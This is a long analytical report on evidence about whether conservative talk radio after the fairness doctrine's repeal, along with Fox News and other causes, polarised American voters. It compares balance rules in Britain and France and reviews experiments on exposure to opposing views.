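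Xiong also checks places with almost no radio. The government restricts transmitters in the National Radio Quiet Zone, around the border between Virginia and West Virginia, to protect scientific research and intelligence gathering. In counties with few FM stations generally, a 10 per cent longer commute went with a Republican gain about 0.6 points larger after 1988. If radio caused this link, it should disappear in the quiet zone. Xiong finds no significant link there and takes this as support for radio being the cause.

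The check is weak because it uses only 340 county election results, or 608 after Xiong adds other "radio deserts". The margins of error in both versions are wide enough to include the link found elsewhere, so the test would probably have missed the effect even if it existed. Xiong's comparison of counties where fewer than 80 per cent of households owned a car has the same weakness. It shows no effect, but its margin of error is about nine points either way.

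Amarasinghe and Raschky, in *Competing for Attention*, study Limbaugh's show alone. They too measure competition from FM, because AM signals travel so far that nearly every county could receive the show. Music stations choose locations for commercial reasons, but their signals spill over into places they did not target. In Baca County, Colorado, for example, the coverage areas of several outside stations barely reach the county's edges. Amarasinghe and Raschky treat such small overlaps as accidental and enter them into a standard index of market concentration, which squares each competitor's market share and adds up the results. A high value means Limbaugh had little competition.

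Without controls, counties where accidental competition was one standard deviation weaker gave Donald Trump about 2.5 points more of the vote in 2016 and 3 points more in 2020. With the full set of controls, the coefficients imply a difference of about one point in each election. The index has no significant relation to how counties voted between 1968 and 1984, before the show existed, which supports the claim that the overlaps are accidental.

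These results do not fully match Xiong's account of rural America. Amarasinghe and Raschky leave out counties with fewer than 15,000 people, and when they examine those counties separately, they find very limited evidence of an effect in 2016 and none in 2020. They argue that small overlaps are unlikely to reach inhabited areas in such thinly populated places. That may be right, but the more detailed map of radio signals still provides little evidence of an effect in the most rural counties.

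### Christian radio and Joe Rogan

Places with little radio competition differ from other places in many ways. Another kind of test compares stations that broadcast different messages with similar equipment. McRae (2025), in *From the Pulpit to the Polls*, studied Salem Communications, a Christian broadcaster that began adding conservative political talk to its religious programming in 1995. Salem owned 18 stations in the contiguous United States in 1992, 34 in 1996 and 93 in 2004.

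McRae compares counties whose radio reception differs because of hills. Two counties may be equally far from a transmitter, for example, but a ridge blocks the signal to one of them. McRae used engineering software to estimate the signal each county received and the signal it would have received over flat ground. Among counties with the same flat-ground signal, the differences in signal received come from the terrain, which Salem did not choose for political reasons.

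Between 1992 and 1996, a one-standard-deviation increase in Salem's signal strength raised the Republican presidential share by 0.8 percentage points. In the quarter of counties with the most evangelical Protestants, the increase was about 1.25 points. McRae found no such effect for two other Christian networks, one of which avoided political commentary while the other put moral activism ahead of elections. This suggests Salem's politics mattered more than its religion. The most direct test compares counties where Salem's signal stayed the same while its programming changed in 1995. The estimate is similar in size but too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

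When McRae extends the period to 2004, the average effect falls to 0.4 points and is no longer statistically significant, but the effect in strongly evangelical counties rises to about 1.6 points. Another method, which follows each county from the first increase in its signal, gives a much larger shift of around 5 points that persists for several elections. McRae's evidence is stronger for an early effect among receptive audiences than for a large, lasting effect everywhere.

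Research on podcasts shows that a one-sided host can move voters in either direction. In *The Joe Rogan Effect*, Ash, Galletta and colleagues (2026) studied Joe Rogan, the most popular podcaster among young American men. Rogan is also the leading commentator for the Ultimate Fighting Championship (UFC), which stages mixed martial arts events around the country. When an event came to an area, Google searches for Rogan rose and young men there spent more time on his podcast. Ash and colleagues compared these young men with women and older people in the same area to account for other local changes.

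On average the events did not change which party's primaries young men voted in, but this average combines two opposite effects. In 2016 and 2020, when Rogan spoke well of Bernie Sanders, a left-wing candidate for the Democratic nomination, more young men voted in Democratic primaries after an event. In 2024, when he had come to favour Trump, more voted in Republican primaries. Ash and colleagues found these effects only in primaries where the favoured candidate was standing, and found nothing similar after boxing matches or NASCAR races. This evidence suggests that conservative talk radio pushed votes to the right because its hosts were conservative, and that different hosts could have pushed them to the left.

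### When votes shifted, and whose

The studies disagree about when radio began to have an effect. Pienkny sees a gap by the 1992 election, Xiong finds a break soon after 1988, and McRae finds an effect of Salem by 1996. Amarasinghe and Raschky find no clear effect of Limbaugh before the 2000 election, then a growing effect until 2020.

Amarasinghe and Raschky explain the delay by saying that Limbaugh attracted little attention until March 1994, when he spread a false rumour that Vince Foster, a confidant of the Clintons, had been murdered. This is hard to reconcile with the size of his audience, which Pienkny puts at about five million listeners a week in 1990 and more than 17 million by 1993.

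Differences in the data are a more likely explanation. Amarasinghe and Raschky took their list of stations from the show's website, so their map shows the network as it was late in the show's life. It may not accurately show what people in a county could hear in 1992, and measuring exposure inaccurately tends to make an effect harder to detect. They also measure one show, while Pienkny measures the whole format. The effect therefore seems more likely to have started early. But Pienkny and Xiong could also have picked up something else that affected the same counties in the early 1990s, in which case the later date would be more accurate.

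Researchers also disagree about whether talk radio converted voters or brought existing Republicans to the polls. Pienkny finds no clear effect on turnout after controlling for population density, and concludes that the shows changed people's minds. McRae also finds no change in turnout, and estimates that Salem persuaded about 3 per cent of the listeners who would not otherwise have voted Republican. Amarasinghe and Raschky put the equivalent figure for Limbaugh in 2020 at about 10.8 per cent, but suspect that turnout explains much of it. They suggest that he motivated committed conservatives and left Democrats lukewarm, and so more likely to stay at home.

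Total turnout cannot show whether a party gained votes because people switched sides or because different people voted. Suppose a county has 1,000 voters, divided equally between the parties. If 20 Democrats switch sides, the Republicans win by 520 to 480. If 20 Democrats instead stay at home and 20 Republicans who usually abstain vote, the result and the turnout are the same, but nobody has changed party.

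### Opinions, labels and feelings

Amarasinghe and Raschky matched their measure of exposure to Limbaugh with a national survey of about 530,000 respondents between 2006 and 2020. In counties with more exposure, Republicans were more likely to say that they were strongly conservative, and Democrats were more likely to say that they were moderate. People in these counties did not differ systematically from others in their views on abortion, gay marriage, immigration, gun control or environmental regulation.

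Both groups had therefore moved to the right, at least in the labels they chose. This widens the gap between the parties only if Republicans moved further than Democrats. Amarasinghe and Raschky also sort people into parties by how they voted, and Limbaugh may have changed some of those votes, so some of the difference could come from people changing groups, as in the invented town of 200 voters.

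Limbaugh may have had more influence on how listeners interpreted events. After mass shootings, Republicans' support for stricter gun laws fell relative to that of people in neither party, and this difference was larger in counties with more exposure to the show. After Limbaugh's death in February 2021, the number of people vaccinated against Covid-19 rose faster in the counties with the most exposure, especially among people over 65. He had told listeners not to get vaccinated, so the end of his live show could explain the change. But his death, like the repeal, affected the whole country at once, and it came when vaccine supply and eligibility rules were changing from week to week.

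The same authors come closest to testing the claim that talk radio polarised Americans. They calculated eight measures of polarisation from national election surveys between 1988 and 2020. The measure nearest to affective polarisation is how differently people felt about the two parties, and they found no effect on it. They estimate that people in a county with one standard deviation more exposure scored less than a tenth of a point differently on a 100-point scale, and the margin of error excludes a difference of more than about one point. The result for Republicans alone is not clearly different from zero either.

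Some other measures did change, but in different directions for the two parties. In counties with more exposure, Republicans' opinions were more consistently on one side and matched their party better, while Democrats' opinions were less consistent and matched their party less well. Amarasinghe and Raschky conclude that the show increased polarisation, particularly among Republicans, but their combined index for both parties rises only slightly, and the evidence for that rise is weak. Limbaugh seems to have made Republicans more uniform, which is a form of sorting, but there is little sign that he made the average person dislike the other party more.

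The evidence about politicians is more suggestive. Pienkny compared House candidates using ideology scores estimated from who donated to them. In the mid-1980s, Republican candidates had similar scores in areas with high and low predicted growth in talk radio. Ten years later, those in the high-growth areas were more conservative. The difference between the top and bottom quarters of counties would be roughly a tenth of a typical Republican candidate's score. Democratic candidates showed no clear shift.

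This is ideological polarisation, because one party's politicians moved away from the centre while the other party's did not. It also suggests how a radio show could affect people who never listened to it, since everyone in a district has the same representative. But if talk radio brought in new and more conservative donors, a candidate's score could change even if the candidate's positions stayed the same.

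### From gaps between counties to a national effect

A gap of about four points in presidential voting, Pienkny's headline figure, does not mean that talk radio raised the Republicans' national vote by four points. Every county had some talk radio, and the comparison shows only how much further some moved than others. Suppose that half of all voters live in counties with high exposure and half in counties with low exposure. Very different national effects could then produce the same gap:

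| What talk radio did | High-exposure counties | Low-exposure counties | Gap | National effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved voters everywhere, but some more than others | +6 | +2 | 4 | +4 |
| Moved voters only where exposure was high | +4 | 0 | 4 | +2 |
| Won votes in some places and provoked a backlash in others | +2 | −2 | 4 | 0 |

None of the studies can distinguish these cases, because their methods remove whatever all counties had in common. That includes any influence Limbaugh had on the Republican Party's national message, on newspapers that reported what he said, and on Democrats who organised against him. The national effect could therefore be larger or smaller than the gap. Election results do not help much, because so many other things affect a national election. Bill Clinton won the presidency in 1992 and 1996 while talk radio was booming, but he could have won in any of the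 three cases.

The repeal's effect on voters depends on how much talk radio it added, multiplied by the effect of each addition. These studies estimate only how talk radio affected voters. If satellites and music's move to FM would have produced half of the growth in talk radio anyway, the repeal would account for about two points of the four-point gap. The studies also compare larger and smaller amounts of conservative talk, in markets where the usual alternative was music. None compares a station that airs one side with a station that airs both, so they cannot show what would have happened if the doctrine had led stations to add liberal hosts instead of avoiding politics.

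Most of the evidence also concerns votes, which are a poor guide to polarisation. The only division these results show fairly directly is geographical. Counties that had voted alike for two decades before the repeal voted differently afterwards, and in Xiong's data the growing divide between rural and urban voters was concentrated where people drove furthest and had the fewest stations to choose from. Neighbouring counties can start to vote differently without their residents holding more extreme opinions or liking each other any less.

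## Other causes of American polarisation, and countries that kept balance rules

The repeal cannot have started a change that was already under way in August 1987, though it may have sped one up. The clearest example is the growing distance between the parties in Congress. Political scientists place members on a scale according to how they voted in roll calls, so that members who usually vote together sit close together. On this scale the average Democrat and the average Republican were already moving apart in the late 1970s. They continued to do so in the 1990s, when the talk radio host Rush Limbaugh had a national audience, and talk radio may have contributed by then.

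Part of this movement came from the South. Conservative white Southerners mostly voted Democratic until the civil rights laws of the 1960s, then moved to the Republicans over the following decades. Their departure made the Democrats more liberal on average, even if nobody's opinions changed. This process, called sorting, began more than twenty years before the repeal. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, in *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, cite research suggesting that it began at least partly with politicians' strategic choices rather than with a change in voters' views.

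The change in feelings towards the parties is harder to date. Boxell and colleagues calculate that in 1978 the average American who identified with a party rated it 27.4 points higher than the other party on the feeling thermometer, and that by 2020 the gap was 56.3 points. The series starts only nine years before the repeal, so there is little earlier data for comparison. Boxell and colleagues also fit a trend line whose slope can change in 2000. On that line, the gap grows by 0.28 points a year before 2000 and 0.93 points a year afterwards, a difference too large to put down to chance. About three-quarters of the growth on the line comes after 2000.

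They did not test whether the trend changed in 1987, but the slow growth before 2000 limits how sharp any change could have been. Even if the gap had not grown at all before the repeal, it would have needed to grow by only a little under half a point a year from 1987 to 2000 to match the trend they found. That is about half the pace of the next twenty years. Limbaugh already had a huge audience by 1993, so anyone who thinks the repeal drove the rise has to explain why most of the rise came so much later. Partisan radio might have increased polarisation slowly, for instance by changing who stood for office, but with a longer delay, more other causes could explain the rise.

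In the surveys, Americans' ratings of the other party fell by 6.2 points a decade, while the gap between their ratings of the two parties grew by only 5.6, so their ratings of their own party must have fallen slightly too. Regular listening to hostile talk shows could cause this, but Amarasinghe and Raschky found no such effect from Limbaugh's show.

### Fox News

Fox News went on air in 1996, and the fairness doctrine would probably not have covered it. The channel's influence is therefore mostly a rival explanation for polarisation rather than a consequence of the repeal.

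Cable companies added Fox News in some towns earlier than in others, and the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan used this to estimate its effect on the 2000 presidential election. Common Dreams' *Your Worst Fears About Fox News Are Confirmed* (2017) quotes their conclusion that Fox persuaded between 3 and 28 per cent of its viewers to vote Republican. The range is wide because the estimate depends on who counts as a viewer. If Fox wins the Republicans six extra votes in a town, that is 3 per cent of 200 viewers but about 28 per cent of 21 viewers.

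Later studies use the channel's number, because viewers are more likely to come across a low-numbered channel and local cable companies often assigned numbers for historical reasons unrelated to politics. Using this method, Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) confirmed the rough size of the effect in 2000. They also found that the cable channels' political slants moved further apart between 2000 and 2012, and that Fox would have attracted more viewers with a much more centrist slant. The profit motive therefore seems to explain Fox's politics less well than it explains why an AM station would buy a partisan host.

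Martin and Yurukoglu found that cable news polarises viewers only because they prefer news that agrees with them. If liberals and conservatives watched Fox equally, both groups would move to the right, and the gap between them might not change. The gap widens when conservatives choose Fox and liberals choose a channel that moves them left. In *Media Slant and Public Policy Views*, Djourelova, Durante and colleagues (2024) found evidence of both effects. Watching Fox was associated with more conservative policy views, and watching MSNBC, its liberal competitor, with more progressive ones, even among people who reported the same ideology and party.

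*From viewers to voters* (Ash, Galletta and colleagues, 2024) is the longest study, covering the effects of Fox News from 2000 to 2020. It used county election results and survey answers from more than 661,000 Americans, according to *Fox News exposure linked to Republican gains in elections over two decades* (Dolan, 2025). A channel position one standard deviation more favourable to Fox added 22 minutes of viewing a month. It raised the Republican vote share by 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points in recent presidential elections, and by 0.5 to 1.5 points in Senate, House and governor's races. The effects grew over time, particularly in the 2010s.

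The four-point gap that Pienkny attributes to talk radio compares the top and bottom quarters of counties, so it is not directly comparable with these smaller figures. If channel positions follow a bell curve, their top and bottom quarters differ by about 2.5 standard deviations on average, and the equivalent gap for Fox would be about 1.3 to 1.5 points. Even this adjusted comparison does not show which medium mattered more. A channel number changes viewing by less than a minute a day, and we cannot infer from this how much an hour of Fox every evening moves the people who choose to watch it.

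### Opioids, imports and the internet

Some causes outside the media had larger effects on votes. *Republican Support and Economic Hardship* (Arteaga and Barone, 2025) studied the opioid epidemic. It used records from lawsuits against Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, which show that the company marketed its drugs much more heavily in some places than in others. Greater exposure led to more drug deaths and greater reliance on public assistance, and from the mid-2000s it steadily raised the Republican vote. By the 2022 House elections, an increase of one standard deviation in exposure had added 4.5 percentage points to the Republican share.

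A cause like this distorts the estimates for talk radio only if it was strongest in the same counties and acted over the same years. Otherwise it adds to whatever effect talk radio had. The opioid epidemic came too late to explain the effects that Pienkny and Xiong find by the early 1990s, but it could have helped sustain the gap that Pienkny finds in later decades.

Pienkny addresses this by controlling for local cancer rates, which serve as a proxy for opioid marketing because Purdue first promoted its drug for cancer pain. Adding this control, along with income and trade shocks, did not shrink the presidential estimate, so opioid marketing as measured by cancer rates does not explain the result. But cancer rates track the marketing imperfectly, and unmeasured opioid exposure could account for some of the extra deaths that Pienkny attributes to talk radio and some of the extra Republican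 votes.

Competition from Chinese imports is also a poor explanation for the first Republican gains. It grew fastest after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, which is too late to explain a shift in 1992, and it hit places that depended on factories. It may have contributed to the later Republican gains.

The Southern realignment began long enough ago that it could have distorted the early estimates. Pienkny's adjustment for statewide swings removes much of its effect. A difference within Southern states could remain if white rural counties with little talk radio in 1980 were changing parties faster than the cities.

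Fox News could distort the talk-radio results only if it attracted more viewers in the same counties for unrelated reasons. Cable companies had no obvious reason to give it a low channel number wherever FM stations were scarce. But Amarasinghe and Raschky's estimates are more vulnerable than the others to all these later causes, because the effect they find grew between 2000 and 2020, when Fox, imports and opioids were also affecting how people voted.

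The internet came too late to explain polarisation in the early 1990s, and there is also evidence against it being the main cause later. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro found in 2017 that polarisation had grown most among the oldest Americans, who used the internet least. Mountain View Voice's *When it comes to polarization across the globe, America leads the way* (2020) describes that study as challenging the idea that the internet played an outsized role. The age pattern fits talk radio and cable news better, since both have older audiences. It does not prove that either was responsible, because older people differ from younger ones in other ways, such as how long they have supported a party.

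### Trends in twelve countries

If polarisation rose only in the United States, a cause that operated in every rich democracy cannot explain the rise by itself. Boxell and colleagues combined 149 surveys to compare the United States with eleven other countries over about four decades. The table gives the average change in affective polarisation, in points per decade on a 100-point scale.

| Country | Whole period | Before 2000 | After 2000 | Surveys |
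|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | +5.6 | +2.8 | +9.3 | 17 |
| Switzerland | +5.1 | +6.8 | +0.4 | 6 |
| France | +2.6 | +1.5 | +5.1 | 6 |
| Denmark | +2.1 | +1.7 | +3.4 | 12 |
| Canada | +1.5 | −0.1 | +4.7 | 11 |
| New Zealand | +1.4 | −2.7 | +3.4 | 10 |
| Japan | −0.3 | −2.3 | +6.6 | 6 |
| Australia | −0.5 | −4.7 | +0.5 | 10 |
| Britain | −1.1 | −2.0 | −0.1 | 9 |
| Norway | −1.5 | −3.0 | +0.4 | 10 |
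| Sweden | −3.0 | −5.3 | +3.4 | 10 |
| Germany | −3.7 | −4.6 | −2.4 | 42 |

The United States had the largest increase, but some of the other trends are very uncertain. Britain's margin of error runs from a fall of 7.8 points a decade to a rise of 5.6. Switzerland's trend comes from only six surveys and is statistically indistinguishable from the American one. The trends also differ after 2000, when polarisation rose in every country except Britain and Germany.

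For countries with more than two parties, Boxell and colleagues subtract each voter's rating of every other party from the rating of their own, then average the differences, giving more weight to parties with more supporters. A voter might rate her own party, A, at 80, party B at 40 and party C at 60. If B has three times as many supporters as C, the difference of 40 counts three times as much as the difference of 20, and her score is 35. If C later grows to three times B's size, her score falls to 25, even if her ratings stay the same. A change in the party system can therefore look like a change in polarisation. When Boxell and colleagues used only each country's top two parties, Canada's trend turned negative and Japan's rose above the American one, though Japan had only three usable surveys.

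Boxell and colleagues also compared these trends with eight possible causes. In an earlier version, which covered nine countries, they thought the internet and rising inequality fitted the results less well than causes distinctive to the United States, including partisan cable news and growing racial divisions. With twelve countries, the case for cable news is weak. Polarisation tended to rise more where more private 24-hour news channels had appeared, but the link was not statistically significant. Online news, inequality and trade had a weak or negative relationship with polarisation.

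Of the eight factors, none of which was a balance rule, polarisation among politicians had the strongest link. The chance of seeing a link that strong by luck was about 1 per cent for a single factor, but rises to about 8 per cent for eight independent ones. The link is suggestive but does not show the direction of cause, since politicians may respond to voters who already dislike the other side. Talk radio may also be part of the explanation, because Pienkny found more conservative Republican candidates in the areas where it had most room to grow.

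### Britain: due impartiality and GB News

British law is stricter than the fairness doctrine was. The Communications Act 2003 requires Ofcom, the broadcasting regulator, to ensure that television and radio services present news with "due impartiality". It also sets special requirements for programmes on political controversies and current public policy. National channels hold their own licences, so the rules apply to them directly, whereas the fairness doctrine never applied directly to cable networks.

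*Section five* of Ofcom's Broadcasting Code requires "due impartiality", which means impartiality adequate or appropriate to the subject and the programme, not equal time. Presenters outside the news may give their own opinions if the programme, or a linked series, adequately represents other views. On major controversies, the broadcaster must include a wide range of significant views in each programme or in "clearly linked and timely" ones. A British channel therefore cannot rely on an unrelated programme for balance, whereas the fairness doctrine let an American station answer a one-sided programme anywhere in its schedule. The company that runs a British channel may not air its own political opinions. Local radio has a looser duty to avoid giving particular people or views undue prominence across its programmes as a whole.

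GB News, a right-leaning channel launched in 2021, has repeatedly tested these rules. The Desk's *Ofcom says GB News violated rules with political interview* describes an early case, in which Ofcom found that the channel had broken them when two Conservative MPs who presented a morning show interviewed Jeremy Hunt, a fellow Conservative MP.

The Code bars politicians from reading the news or conducting interviews in news programmes unless the circumstances are exceptional. In February 2025 the High Court ruled in GB News's favour that this rule does not cover current affairs programmes, because in law a programme cannot be both news and current affairs. Ofcom (2025) consulted on extending the rule to every type of programme, but decided in October to leave it unchanged. It instead issued guidance that an MP's position will probably affect whether news they present in another type of programme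 is duly impartial.

GB News lost a second case in December 2026. On 12 February 2024, with a general election due within a year, it had let Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, answer questions from a studio audience for a whole programme. Ofcom fined it £100,000 for giving him a "mostly uncontested platform". According to RadioToday's *GB News loses court challenge over Ofcom fine* (2026), the channel said it had planned a series with other party leaders, and that Labour had put its own appearance on hold when Ofcom announced its investigation. The judge said GB News had no "plan B" and held that it should have made other arrangements. She dismissed the challenge to Ofcom's finding. She also refused permission to challenge the fine, according to *Anya Proops KC, Christopher Knight KC, David Glen and Raphael Hogarth* (Crane, 2026). GB News is considering an appeal.

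The judgment came almost three years after the broadcast and more than two years after the election. The penalty may deter broadcasters from airing one-sided programmes in future, but it did not help viewers who had seen only Sunak's side before they voted.

Critics say that Ofcom intervenes too rarely. Barnett (2026), in *Ofcom is not doing its job on impartiality*, cites a week's study of GB News's evening schedule in which 39 of the 42 subjects were news events of the day, though the channel treats the programmes as current affairs. He also cites a survey of 37 European regulators by the think tank Demos. Apart from Britain, only Iceland and Malta gave examples of serving politicians presenting news or current affairs. Barnett says that Ofcom invented the distinction between news and current affairs and that it has no basis in law. That claim is hard to reconcile with the 2025 ruling,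 but his evidence shows how much political programming falls outside the stricter rule.

Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, answered criticism of this kind in Parliament by encouraging two critics to set up a left-wing version of GB News. Two opposing channels would give the country a choice of views, but a person who watched only one would still hear only one side. The 2003 Act requires impartiality within each television service.

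Chris Banatvala, Ofcom's founding director of standards, complains in The New World's *How Ofcom let GB News corrupt British media* that the regulator did not even investigate an interview in which President Trump called climate change a hoax unchallenged. In November 2026 a judge allowed the campaign group Good Law Project to contest Ofcom's refusal to investigate another channel, TalkTV. The group's own account, *WIN* (2026), says the judge allowed three of its four grounds to go to a hearing, and that it will argue that TalkTV's presenters breached due impartiality by repeating the same views. Mortimer (2026), in *Former Ofcom Standards Chief Condemns Watchdog's 'Two Tier' Approach to GB News*, reports that ministers are also "exploring what action to take" about MPs who work as presenters.

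### France and Italy

French regulators used to check balance largely by adding up politicians' airtime. Szczepanski (2026), in *Pluralism of Opinions*, calls this method relatively objective, but it allowed a channel to give every party its share of airtime while its presenters and commentators all argued for the same side.

In November 2021 the press freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders asked France's broadcasting regulator, now called Arcom, to act against CNews, a news channel in the Canal+ group. In February 2024 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ruled that the regulator had to consider speakers other than politicians when assessing balance. Arcom adopted new rules that July. It now considers what everyone on air says and checks for a "manifest and persistent imbalance", judged over at least a month for a news channel.

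In June 2026 Arcom found that CNews had breached this duty in March 2025. Arcom's *Plurality of thought and opinion* (2026) explains how it reached that decision. Staff examined 168 hours of the channel's most popular programmes, which accounted for more than half of its total audience that month. They listed the topics, noted the opinions participants expressed, and compared the space given to opposing views. They found that a single interpretation of events dominated, centred on the supposed threat from immigration and Islam. Presenters often steered the whole discussion, while people who disagreed got less time or had their arguments dismissed.

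Arcom gathered the evidence itself and judged the substance of the arguments, whereas the FCC left the proof to complainants and avoided judging the quality of arguments. Arcom's method catches imbalances that measuring airtime misses, but it also gives officials much more influence over political speech. Another government might use that influence as the Nixon White House tried to use the threat of fairness complaints.

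So far Arcom has issued formal notices, which allow it to begin penalty proceedings if CNews breaches its duty again. CNews rejected the June decision and said it would challenge it (Satellifacts, 2026). In July Arcom sent the channel another notice, over political balance during an election period (Burnod, 2026, *CNews : mise en demeure pour manquement au pluralisme politique en période électorale*). Arcom has also begun monitoring all four national news channels ahead of the next national elections.

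Italy's 2000 *par condicio* ("equal treatment") law is closer to the American equal-time rule. It concerns parties' and candidates' access to broadcasting, especially during campaigns, more than the range of opinions aired at other times. Boxell and colleagues' twelve-country study does not include Italy.

### What balance rules abroad can show

The British and French cases mainly help to show whether a balance rule changes programming, not whether programming changes polarisation. Both countries have a legal duty of balance, and both have a news channel that its critics, and in France the regulator, consider one-sided. The French channel, CNews, was the country's most-watched news channel in 2025, with 3.4 per cent of the television audience against 2.8 per cent for its nearest competitor (Brussels Signal, 2025). A balance rule therefore does not guarantee balanced programmes. Without one,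 both channels might be more partisan and others might have joined them, but the regulators' decisions cannot show that.

There is much less evidence on the later links. Arcom's 168 hours of CNews and the GB News judgments cover what the channels broadcast. Neither measures what viewers came to believe or how they felt about other parties. Boxell and colleagues measure those feelings but do not test whether broadcasting rules affected them. Together, these sources cannot show that a balance rule made anyone less polarised.

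Sorting the twelve countries by whether they have a balance rule would not help much either. Britain and France both have one, but polarisation fell slightly in Britain and rose in France, by about five points a decade after 2000. An unchanged rule also cannot explain a change in polarisation by itself. Britain had required impartiality from commercial television since the 1950s, so the rule was in force both when British polarisation was falling before 2000 and when it was almost level afterwards. At most, the rule might have protected Britain from something that raised polarisation elsewhere.

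Even a neat pattern would have other explanations. Britain has the BBC, a public broadcaster with a far larger audience than any in the United States, and many viewers would get much of their news from it whatever the law said about GB News. Germany, Norway and Sweden elect their parliaments by proportional representation, and their parties often have to govern together, so voters have reasons to tolerate a party that may be their own party's next coalition partner. Public broadcasting, electoral systems and media law often vary together, and twelve countries are too few to separate their effects.

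Low polarisation could also be the reason some countries have balance rules. Parties that trust each other can more easily agree on a rule and on a regulator to enforce it. In a polarised country, each party expects the other to capture the regulator, so the rule may never pass or may not last. Countries with balance rules would then be less polarised even if the rules had no effect on viewers.

A better test would be to follow people within one country while a regulator forced a partisan channel to change. If CNews altered its programmes after the formal notice, researchers could compare its regular viewers with similar people who watched other channels, before and after the change. They would also have to follow viewers who left for another channel or for online video. Otherwise, if the angriest viewers left, researchers could mistake their departure for a change of mind among those who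 stayed.

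## What happens when people are shown news from the other side

To test whether cross-cutting exposure, meaning news or argument from the side a person does not support, makes people less polarised, researchers have changed what individual people see. They have paid Twitter users to follow politicians they oppose, offered Facebook users subscriptions to news outlets they did not follow, and paid Fox News viewers to watch CNN. The county studies of talk radio could not test the effect of such exposure.

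A station can air an opposing view without changing anyone's mind, because listeners may switch off or hear the argument and not believe it. Supporters of balance rules generally assume that airing opposing views does change minds.

### Audiences that switch off

Suppose 1,000 people are listening to a conservative host when a liberal host takes over, and 900 of them change station. The station has met its duty to air both sides, but only 100 of the listeners hear both, and they probably already had the mildest views. Researchers use the term "selective exposure" for this tendency to choose media that fit one's existing views or to avoid political media altogether.

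Selective exposure also complicates experiments. Researchers typically show everyone the same political clip and measure the average change, but that average includes people who would never have chosen to watch it. poliscidata's *Partisan Media Can Reduce Political Polarization* describes a design in which researchers ask people what they would like to watch, then let some of them choose and assign the others a programme at random. This lets them estimate how Fox News affects people who would rather have watched MSNBC or a cooking show.

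People who preferred entertainment changed the most. One viewing shifted their attitudes by close to half the existing gap between the audiences of opposing partisan outlets. People who preferred partisan news changed less, though a programme from the other side sometimes moderated their views. This modest effect may depend on classifying people by the preferences they report. When researchers classified people by the media they actually consumed, those with the most one-sided consumption changed little, and any change came mostly from sources on their own side.

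The people who are easiest to persuade would rather watch something other than the news. When a town had three television channels, they might sit through the news while waiting for a comedy, but with hundreds of channels and a phone, they never have to see it.

In Ghana, researchers randomly assigned commuter minibuses to play live talk radio from a pro-government, pro-opposition or neutral station, or no radio at all. Passengers could not change the station. Those who heard the other side's station became more moderate, while those who heard their own side's station did not become more polarised. The researchers had expected some moderation because Ghana's politics were still changing, so Americans with long-standing party loyalties might be less affected.

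### Audiences that do not believe what they hear

People tend to distrust the other side's media without knowing much about them. Peterson and Kagalwala, in *When Unfamiliarity Breeds Contempt*, linked survey answers to web browsing records and found that people were hostile to opposing news sources they rarely encountered. They argue that this hostility rests partly on inaccurate stereotypes, which exposure can correct. The evidence that exposure has this effect is mixed. *Partisan media effects beyond one-shot experimental designs* (2022) reports an experiment in which people used an online news portal for a week. When their feeds featured the other side's outlets, Democrats became less inclined to think Fox News unfair, but Republicans' view of MSNBC did not improve.

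Distrust can do more than weaken an opposing argument. Glaeser and Sunstein, in *Why Does Balanced News Produce Unbalanced Views?*, show how two people can hear the same balanced programme, reason sensibly about it and end up further apart. They call one mechanism asymmetric Bayesianism, after Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

odds after hearing an argument = odds before × likelihood ratio

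The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a person thinks she is to hear an argument if its conclusion is true than if it is false. If the ratio is 1, the argument is not evidence either way. For an argument against a claim, she divides her odds that the claim is true by the ratio, instead of multiplying.

Suppose a town is arguing over a new nuclear plant. Anna thinks there is a 60% chance that the plant is safe, and Ben thinks 40%. They watch a programme in which an engineer defends the plant and a campaigner attacks it. Anna trusts the engineer and gives his argument a ratio of 3, but she distrusts the campaigner and gives hers only 1.2. Ben does the reverse.

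Anna starts with odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. She multiplies by 3 and divides by 1.2, which gives 3.75, or a probability of about 79%. Ben starts with odds of 0.67, multiplies by 1.2 and divides by 3, which gives 0.27, or about 21%. The programme has widened the gap between them from 20 percentage points to 58. If both had given each speaker a ratio of 3, the two arguments would have cancelled out and neither would have changed their view.

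The effect of the balanced programme also depends on what they would have heard otherwise:

| What each person hears | Anna | Ben | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither speaker | 60.0% | 40.0% | 20.0 |
| Only the speaker they distrust | 55.6% | 44.4% | 11.1 |
| Both speakers | 78.9% | 21.1% | 57.9 |
| Only the speaker they trust | 81.8% | 18.2% | 63.6 |

Hearing both sides leaves Anna and Ben far more divided than hearing neither, but slightly less divided than if each had heard only a speaker they trust. A balance rule could therefore polarise people like them if it leads a station to replace music with debate, but could reduce division slightly if it adds an opposing speaker to a programme they already follow.

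In this example, the distrusted speaker still has some influence in the intended direction. A backlash, in which an opposing argument strengthens the view it attacks, requires a ratio below 1. This could happen if Anna took the campaigner's argument as a sign of desperation and concluded that the case against the plant was weak. With a ratio of 0.8, hearing the campaigner alone would raise her confidence in the plant's safety from 60% to 65%.

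Glaeser and Sunstein also describe a "memory boomerang", in which the same information brings different memories and convictions to mind in different people. A report on a reactor fault might remind Ben of past accidents and Anna of exaggerated scares. They consider a remedy, the "surprising validator", a speaker whom the audience trusts and does not expect to take that side. If an engineer whom Anna respected made the campaigner's case, she might give it a ratio of 3. Under the fairness doctrine, a partisan station could usually pick someone its listeners were unlikely to trust to present the opposing view.

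### Opposing politicians on Twitter

The best-known evidence of backlash comes from Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*. In October 2017 they surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. A week later they offered a randomly chosen group $11 to follow a bot (an automated account) for a month. They told the group that the bot would retweet 24 messages a day, but not what the messages would be about. Democrats received a conservative bot and Republicans a liberal one. The bots drew on a list of 4,176 political accounts belonging to politicians, commentators, media organisations and campaign groups.

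About 65% of the Democrats and 57% of the Republicans accepted. To check that they were reading the messages, the researchers paid them up to $18 more to complete weekly surveys with questions about the content. The bots also tweeted a picture of an animal twice a day and deleted it before each survey. About 62% of those who followed a bot could answer all the questions about its messages, and half could identify the animal.

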